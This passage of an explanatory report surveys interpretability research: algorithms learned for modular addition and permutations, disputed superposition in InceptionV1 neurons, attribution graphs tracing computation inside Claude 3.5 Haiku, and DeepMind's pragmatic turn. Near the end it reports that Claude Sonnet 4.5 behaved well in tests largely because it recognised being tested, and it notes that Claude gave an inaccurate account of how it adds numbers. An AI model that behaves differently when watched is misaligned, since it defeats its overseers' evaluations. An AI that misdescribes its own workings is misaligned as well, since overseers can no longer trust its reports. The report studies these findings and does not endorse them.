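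In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers that describes a movement in space. It multiplies the two matrices to get the matrix for the combined shuffle, then scores each candidate by how well it matches the result. For clock arithmetic the movements are rotations, so multiplying their matrices adds the angles, and the earlier algorithm is a special case. Their evidence was much like Nanda and colleagues'. The predicted patterns explained 85 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and deleting the rest did not increase its loss.

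Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in one trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They found that most units take only a few distinct values, depending on which of several sets, called cosets, a shuffle belongs to.

A simplified version of one of their units tests whether the combined shuffle moves the item in place 1 to place 5. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5, where the item could be after the first shuffle. The unit takes the value of the place where the first shuffle puts the item, then subtracts the value of the place whose item the second shuffle moves to place 5. If both are place 2, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and the item ends up in place 5. If the second shuffle fills place 5 from place 4 instead,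 the total is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the item ends up somewhere else. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of item and place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

An MLP unit also outputs zero when its total is negative, so one unit would sometimes give a false match. A second unit with the signs reversed outputs a positive number in these cases, just as units A and B together computed an absolute value in the small network at the start of this report. Stander and colleagues predicted that their networks would work even better if every unit computed an absolute value by itself. When they made this change, the loss fell to a tiny fraction of its former value. They also predicted that the networks would work just as well if they reversed the sign of both shuffles' contributions, but would fail badly if they reversed only one. Accuracy was 100 per cent in the first case and zero in the second.

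These predictions are impressive, and Stander and colleagues argued that cosets also explained most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence. But they were cautious about the field because two teams with full access to the same tiny networks had reached different conclusions.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the dispute with a stricter test: someone who understands a small network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input. For shuffles of five items, trying every input means checking 14,400 pairs.

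Their program builds an idealised version of the network that follows a given explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it works out how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised version, then calculates the most that the real network's deviations from this version could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the deviations can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program can't guarantee the answer for that pair. A bad explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

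They applied this to 100 networks. The accuracy they could guarantee from the coset explanation was zero per cent for all of them, although the networks were right every time. Chughtai and colleagues' explanation was also incomplete, because it did not describe how the MLP units multiply the matrices.

Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had missed. Each unit is tied to points that the shuffles rearrange among themselves, such as the corners of a tetrahedron when there are four items. This structure implies both the matrix patterns and the cosets, so both teams had described individual units correctly but had not worked out how the units fit together. It also explains why networks learn one kind of matrix more often than another of the same size. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 units for the first kind and 100 for the second.

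The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and its program took about a third as long as trying every pair. The explanation gave no guarantee for roughly half the networks. The researchers inspected these and found that many did not fit the explanation, which they might not have noticed without the failed proofs.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and got results in the same direction. A successful intervention may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong explanation can predict it too. But a proof can give a poor guarantee for an explanation that is largely right. The coset explanation got a guarantee of zero even though much of it was right, and Wu and colleagues concede that their translation of it into a program may have been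 too pessimistic. A poor guarantee is therefore only a reason to investigate further, although a good one is strong evidence for an explanation.

### One algorithm after all?

The argument about clocks and pizzas has also moved towards a single account. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks of many sizes and types and examined the total input to each MLP unit, before the unit cuts off negative values. In the first layer, this total was nearly always a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with no products. Some of the disagreement with Nanda and colleagues may arise because the earlier formulas described the units' outputs, and cutting off part of a sum of waves can create products.

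McCracken and colleagues compare the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller clocks, but each frequency can still narrow the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. A few frequencies together then leave one number that clearly fits best. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers confirmed this over a wide range of moduli. Because these groups of nearby numbers are a looser version of Stander and colleagues' cosets, the researchers suggest that one principle may cover both clock arithmetic and shuffles.

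Largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then compared the two kinds of transformer directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They analysed 703 trained networks and found that those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were nearly identical. In both, the totals reaching the first-layer units formed a disc of midpoints, as in the pizza. The same was true of the original clock network, which they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

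That may be too sweeping. Their networks learned addition modulo 59, mostly from 90 per cent of the pairs, whereas Nanda and colleagues used addition modulo 113 and 30 per cent of the pairs. McCracken and colleagues also found the clock's waves in *a* + *b* in the later layers of deeper transformers. The revision changes the account of how the network gets from two separate angles to their sum, which was the step with the weakest evidence. It leaves the circles, the few frequencies, the final scoring formula and the ablations intact.

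Theorists have continued to study the task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses mathematically how two-layer networks learn the waves and use them to produce an answer.

### Small, complete and already familiar

Several conditions that made this work possible are rare elsewhere. The task has so few inputs that researchers could run all of them and plot what every unit did on each one. They could also retrain the network hundreds of times to see which findings were specific to one run. In Nanda and colleagues' first five runs, for instance, the algorithm was the same each time but the frequencies differed.

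Full access also mattered because it let the researchers do more than read the weights. They could remove a whole wave from the network's output and leave everything else untouched. Silencing units one at a time might never have revealed a frequency, because each frequency is spread across dozens of units.

But Jonas and Kording had nearly the same access to the 6502 and did not know what to look for. People who study modular addition already have the right mathematics, because breaking a pattern into waves is the standard way to analyse anything that repeats around a circle. That mathematics played the same role as the library of known circuits engineers use to find an adder in a netlist.

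Finding the structure in a network trained on modular multiplication depends on choosing the right mathematics. An earlier study looked for waves in such networks and reported that they used every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock account to these networks using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, multiplication means moving round a circle, as modular addition does. A wave that is simple in that order looks like a jumble of every frequency in the usual order, so someone could have all the weights and still see no structure.

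Even with these advantages, the work was slow and the first explanations were incomplete. McCracken and colleagues list open questions, including how many units each frequency needs, and why a one-layer network uses nearly every frequency when the codes for its input numbers are fixed but only a handful when it can learn them. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took much manual effort and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on one task. The findings may also extend to larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that reuses one addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and days of the week.

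## The disputed neurons of an image-recognition network

Researchers studying modular addition could use existing mathematics about circles, but no such mathematics explains how to recognise a dog in a photograph. InceptionV1, a 2014 network, learned to do this and to sort photographs into many other categories. Its weights are public, so researchers have had full access to it for years. A team at OpenAI published an influential account of its neurons in 2020. In October 2026, a member of that team argued that a central part of the account was wrong.

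### Features, circuits and cells

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) takes cell biology as its model. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* showed seventeenth-century readers a microscopic world they had never seen, and in 1839 Theodor Schwann made three general claims about cells. Biologists still accept that the cell is the basic unit of living things, but Schwann was badly wrong that cells form much as crystals do. Olah and colleagues made three claims of their own about neural networks because they thought strong claims were worth stating even if they might prove wrong.

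"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claimed that a network consists of features, such as curves or floppy ears, and that each feature corresponds to one neuron or a combination of neurons in a layer. It also claimed that the weights join features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms. Its last claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The paper acknowledged that the evidence for universality was anecdotal, consisting mainly of a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, seen in several image networks. This claim matters because if every network had its own unrelated features and circuits, researchers would have to start again with each new one.

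### Ten neurons that detect curves

Each neuron in InceptionV1 applies the same weights to every patch of an image. Layer 3b, an early layer, has ten neurons that respond to curves, each most strongly to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied these neurons in *Curve Detectors* because they seemed only slightly more complex than edge detectors, whose existence hardly anyone disputes. Many researchers doubted that networks had neurons that detect more complex things, such as ears and faces.

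Some of the methods came from neuroscience. The team drew artificial curves, and the best ones raised a neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to make a chosen neuron fire more. For these neurons, the resulting images always showed curves.

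Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron 3b:379 had responded to them. When it fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve in roughly the right orientation. But most of its firing was weak and harder to explain. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output. The team blamed labelling errors for part of the rest. After hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see after-images of curves, and a closer analysis revealed faint curves in many images he had labelled as having none. The team may well be right, though people who already believe a neuron detects curves will find it easy to explain away the exceptions.

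The weights provided better evidence than tuning alone, which would have been weak evidence, as it was for the transistors in the 6502 that seemed tuned to brightness. Each curve detector in 3b takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects it to each of them. The positive weights trace the curve if the earlier neuron is a curve detector with the same orientation, while the weights along the curve are negative if it has the opposite orientation. The neuron therefore fires when small pieces of curve line up to form a larger one.

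The team tested this account by building curve detectors without any training. They wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers according to their understanding of the algorithm. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the handmade neurons responded approximately like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that the trained neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the trained curve detectors.

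The team had expected to need a week to understand the ten neurons, and they spent months. The first five layers alone contain 1,056.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best known is 4e:55, neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded from feature visualisation that it responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They called such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

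A circuit for cars suggested why these neurons exist. One neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no neuron just for cars, and the car signal spreads over several neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network was saving neurons by representing cars with a combination of neurons that also detect other things, which they called superposition.

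A made-up layer shows how it could work. Three neurons, D1, D2 and D3, each respond to one breed of dog, and a car switches on all three. Two units in the next layer recover the car and the first breed:

car = max(0, D1 + D2 + D3 − 2)

breed 1 = max(0, D1 − D2 − D3)

| In the photograph | D1 | D2 | D3 | Car unit | Breed 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Breed 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
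| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Breed 1 and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All three breeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three neurons can store four features as long as only one appears at a time. When a dog and a car appear together, the dog disappears, and three dogs together look like a car. Larger layers could store many more features than they have neurons. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

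If networks work this way, a list of what activates a neuron reveals little about its purpose. D1 responds to both cars and a breed of dog only because the two rarely appear in the same photograph.

### Pulling the overlap apart

Researchers responded by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features. It rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a sum of components:

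*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a fixed baseline, each *d* is a direction (a fixed pattern across the neurons), and each *f* is the amount of that pattern present for the current input. There are usually several times more components than neurons. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *x* accurately and penalises it for a high total of *f* values, so it learns to use few components at a time.

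In the made-up layer, a car gives the activations (1, 1, 1). The autoencoder could represent this as three breeds of dog at once, with *f* values adding up to 3. If it has a separate component for cars, scaled to the same length as the others, it needs only one *f* value, √3 (about 1.73). The penalty therefore favours a car component if cars are common enough to justify using a component for them.

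In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's first five layers, with two to eight times as many components as neurons. The ten curve detectors leave gaps between some orientations, and Gorton found components that filled several of them. Another neuron in layer 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two components that each responded to one curve and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third component became weaker and the other two became stronger.

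Sparse autoencoders seem to separate features in superposition here, but Gorton offered these results as examples and did not measure how typical they were. The split of the double-curve neuron also depends on a penalty the researcher chooses, so it is unclear whether the network itself treats the two curves separately. Sparse autoencoders still became a standard tool for language models, though they can also produce interpretable-looking features from networks with random weights.

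### The same neurons, read again

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his former colleagues had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. He blames the apparent disorder in InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools.

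The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how the essay reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from fireboats, while round objects such as balls and wheels inhibit it. On this view, feature visualisation misled the 2020 team. The technique searches for an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs include so many cats and dogs, it tends to add whiskers and fur, even when the neuron detects only a shape. Cammarata's newer version keeps the search closer to how real photographs activate the network. He also looks at which images inhibit a neuron most.

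"V shape" is a broad description, and it is easy to see a V in a cat, a fox or a flame after the fact. The description also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs. A better test would be to show the neuron plain Vs with no fur or metal, and cat faces with their pointed outlines rounded off. The curve detectors passed a similar test with artificial curves.

Cammarata has a stronger argument about the car circuit. According to 高, he found that the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera. Cars often face the camera, so the car signal passes through these neurons on its way to later circuits for both cars and dogs. Superposition also requires something that recovers the car from the combination, as the car unit does in the made-up layer. Cammarata reports that no later neuron in InceptionV1 does this. Other researchers can check this in the weights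 without agreeing on what to call the neurons. Cammarata adds that he knows of no other published circuit that shows superposition in this form.

InceptionV1's last layer was a bigger problem, because the original researchers found almost none of its neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata made architectural changes that others had developed to help deep layers learn, then retrained the network at the same size on the same data. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easily interpretable in the improved network, though it has different weights from the ones people had studied since 2020. The result is good evidence that a network can recognise photographs without a last layer that is hard to interpret, but it does not establish why the original's was.

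To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and watched its least legible neurons develop. He found that they started by responding to one thing and came to respond to related things, which he calls recursive generalisation. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these might call the neuron polysemantic. The explanation could easily become too flexible, since a long enough chain of associations can link almost any two things, but copies of the network saved during training can show whether the neuron went through the intermediate steps.

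Cammarata tried to force superposition to appear by cutting layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks combine unrelated features when they run short of neurons, each of these ten should have responded to a mixture of unrelated features. Instead, each covered a broader but recognisable category. One neuron responded to curves and rings in general, doing the work of ten curve detectors, and two others responded to round shapes.

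This counts against a simple version of the superposition hypothesis. But superposition saves neurons only when features seldom occur together, and simple shapes such as curves and circles occur together all the time. Someone who believes in superposition could therefore expect an early layer with too few neurons to represent less detail, and look for overlap among rarer features deeper in the network. Cammarata trained the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that it stayed broadly legible, with one neuron for many kinds of car in the small versions and separate neurons for particular cars in the large ones.

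### Neurons in language models

The case against studying single neurons had seemed even stronger in language models. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 a rater at Anthropic gave the neurons of a small language model a median interpretability score of 0 out of 14. The components from a sparse autoencoder had a median of 12. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

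Cammarata's essay gives very different figures for a more recent model, Qwen3-32B. This model's neurons can have strong positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 per cent had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent remained unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the analyst to ignore it. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

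Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire and with Cammarata as a co-author. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The model depends mostly on a small share of strong activations, since setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero for each token raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent.

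They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its firings by the role they played. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A model given only a description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly lenient. If half the passages make the neuron fire, a description that misses one in ten of those passages but causes no false alarms will score 95 per cent. The missed passages could easily include all those in which the neuron plays a rare second role.

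In one of the harder tests, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage caused by removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve. In another, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description based only on an accidental pattern in the collection would be unlikely to make this possible.

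### Support and objections

Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

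The number of jobs a neuron has can depend on how a job is defined. For example, a neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if they are defined by its inputs, but only one if they are defined by its output.

The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. People want to interpret networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where it matters most. The writer asks for tests on gibberish, on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, on prompts written to defeat its safety training, and on "glitch tokens", which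 make models behave strangely. The reported scores don't rule out that the descriptions would fail on such texts, though the objection doesn't show that they would.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about sparsity on 23 open models. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to stay active per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Within each of four families of ordinary (non-expert) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

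| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also points out that Goodfire's test left untouched the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. These results mean that someone who understood every neuron in a large model might still have to follow hundreds of thousands of them to explain one word of its output.

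Another reply, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026), accepts much of what Goodfire says about neurons. Linsefors still expects superposition, or overlapping features, in the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, because that list needs much more compression. Linsefors thinks overlap in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If so, the neurons could be legible even though the information passing between them is in superposition, and Cammarata's evidence about neurons would not settle whether networks use superposition.

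Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the studies.

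### A third account of the curves

Researchers have also revised their account of the curve detectors, the 2020 programme's strongest example. A curve can point in any direction, so its possible orientations form a continuous circle. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that neurons and sparse autoencoders both break this circle up. The original neurons cover it in coarse slices with gaps between them, and an autoencoder's components cover it in finer slices. The paper's method groups several components into a block, and a single block covered every orientation.

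Some families of curve neurons respond the same way to a curve and to that curve rotated by 180 degrees. In the new account, they read a wave that completes two cycles in a full turn, much like one of the higher frequencies in the modular-addition network. Such waves are a standard part of describing a circle, so a neuron that responds to two opposite curves may not be an accidental mixture or a case of one function developing from another.

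The weights of the original InceptionV1 stayed the same throughout these revisions, while researchers changed the pictures they used to see what a neuron preferred, the images they compared, and the mathematics they tried on its activations. Full access let them repeat and correct one another's work, but it did not settle what to count as a single thing. *Curve Detectors* had already described this difficulty in a layer 4a neuron. The neuron seemed to detect upward curves but also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. The team then noticed that the photographs showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. They decided the neuron was better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, and said this was a judgement call.

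## Tracing computation inside Claude

The 2020 account of InceptionV1 borrowed a few ideas from cell biology. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic that included Olah, took the comparison much further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They set out to reverse engineer some of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic had released the previous October. They point out that simple training algorithms seem to produce intricate mechanisms, much as evolution produces intricate organisms from simple principles. They liken their tools to a microscope, features to cells, and their maps of how features interact to a brain's wiring diagram. They add that the comparison with cells is loose, because features are still less clearly defined than cells.

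A microscope shows the specimen itself, but Lindsey and colleagues mostly study a substitute for the model. The accuracy of their findings about the model depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles it.

### A substitute with readable parts

The team built the substitute because they thought neurons in language models typically do several unrelated jobs, a view that Cammarata now disputes. They kept Claude's attention heads and trained a second network, a "cross-layer transcoder", to replace the MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place.

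Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the design. Each feature reads a token's list of numbers at one layer and can add to the output of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the third MLP, for example, is

*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁*a*₁ + *W*₂*a*₂ + *W*₃*a*₃

Here *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the activations of the features that read from the first three layers, and each *W* is a table of weights that turns one set of activations into a contribution to the third MLP's output. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder is trained to use few features at a time. The transcoder for Claude has 30 million features. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

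On its own, a transcoder only roughly reproduces the MLPs it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, and the most likely next token stayed the same for half of a varied set of prompts. They had excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with high confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

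The researchers then correct the copy separately for each prompt. They measure the errors in the transcoder's predictions and add the missing amounts back as "error nodes". They also reuse Claude's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy to an approximation of a curve near one point, which can become inaccurate farther away.

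### A graph for one prompt

With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight. A program draws these contributions as arrows in an "attribution graph".

One of the team's prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The made-up numbers below show how a graph might account for a feature that makes the model output "Austin".

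| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "Dallas" feature, directly | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error node | | | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.9 |

Suppose the feature switches on only if its total exceeds 1. According to the graph, removing "Texas" should then switch it off, because only 0.7 is left. Removing only the direct contribution from "Dallas" leaves 1.7, so the feature should stay on.

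Real graphs can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues' program typically discards about nine tenths of the nodes, which leaves a graph that explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it on Claude. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital, although the researchers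 also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operates in parallel.

The team chose its labels and groups before measuring the effects, so it could not adjust them to fit the results. But the method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the measured effects. It holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in Claude's answers. Some interventions also had to push features well beyond their normal levels. To make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, the team had to raise the "synonym" features to six times their level in an ordinary prompt, which could cause effects that the features never normally have.

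### A rhyme chosen in advance

Claude writes one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming poem by starting each line freely and looking for a rhyme when it reaches the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise this way. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

When the researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found important features active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit".

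The researchers then suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" at different points in the poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison, and when the team suppressed those features, Claude used wording that led to "habit" instead.

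The researchers repeated the experiment on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Claude ended the line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem, the first line ended in "light" and Claude had originally ended the second with "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so Claude probably wouldn't have built a sensible line around it without the intervention.

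The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed the features in the rest, or Claude may not always plan. Still, the researchers had expected improvisation and the graph suggested planning, so the result did more than confirm what they already believed. Jonas and Kording's methods never gave them a hypothesis about the 6502 that they could test in this way.

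### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude's method of addition differs from both the one taught in school and the wave-based one in the small modular-addition network. To see what each feature contributes, the researchers gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature that depends on the total shows up as a diagonal band, because sums with the same total lie on a diagonal.

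For 36 + 59, they found features that estimate the size of the answer and others that find its last digit.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 59 | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combining the numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the answer is 95. A rough estimate is good enough whenever it is off by less than 5. The last digit comes from what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use.

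The researchers asked Claude how it got 95. Claude described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the calculation in this conversation too and found the same features as before. Claude was right that 6 and 9 are combined, but it left out the rough estimate and described a carried 1 instead. Asking a model how it works is therefore not enough to find out. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic by being trained on the answers.

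The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. In one passage, Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This supports the team's reading of the feature better than more sums would have, because a label based only on arithmetic prompts could easily have been too narrow. The team does not yet know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

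### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successful cases, and they warn that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The findings therefore show that Claude can plan a rhyme but don't establish how often it does.

The error nodes are one reason for the failures, because nobody can interpret them. An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so an analyst who traces an answer back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

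The graphs show what information attention heads moved from one token to another, but not why they moved it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the features for "opposite" seemed to work largely by changing where the heads attended, which the graphs could not show. They describe this as a kind of counterexample to their method. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns through features and add those explanations to the graphs, along with a study of how transcoders can misrepresent a mechanism.

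Each graph also applies to only one prompt, because the error nodes and attention patterns change with the input. The weights of the small absolute-value network explained its output for every possible number, but a graph for 36 + 59 may not explain the output even for 36 + 58. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the transcoder's weights directly, since these are the same for every prompt. This worked for adding small numbers, but in general the weights included many connections that interfered with one another, which made the weights harder to interpret than the graphs.

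### DeepMind gives up on completeness

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier led the study of modular addition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new aim as helping artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. The team picks a problem that matters for this aim, uses a task on current models as a proxy for it, and judges its work by results on that task. It tries the simplest methods first, whether they involve looking inside the model or not.

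Nanda, Engels and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed never to misbehave in Anthropic's standard tests, largely because it could tell when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt that suggested a test and one that did not, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. With this change, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than this subtraction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the subtracted pattern might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it could have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it, but they doubt that this happened.

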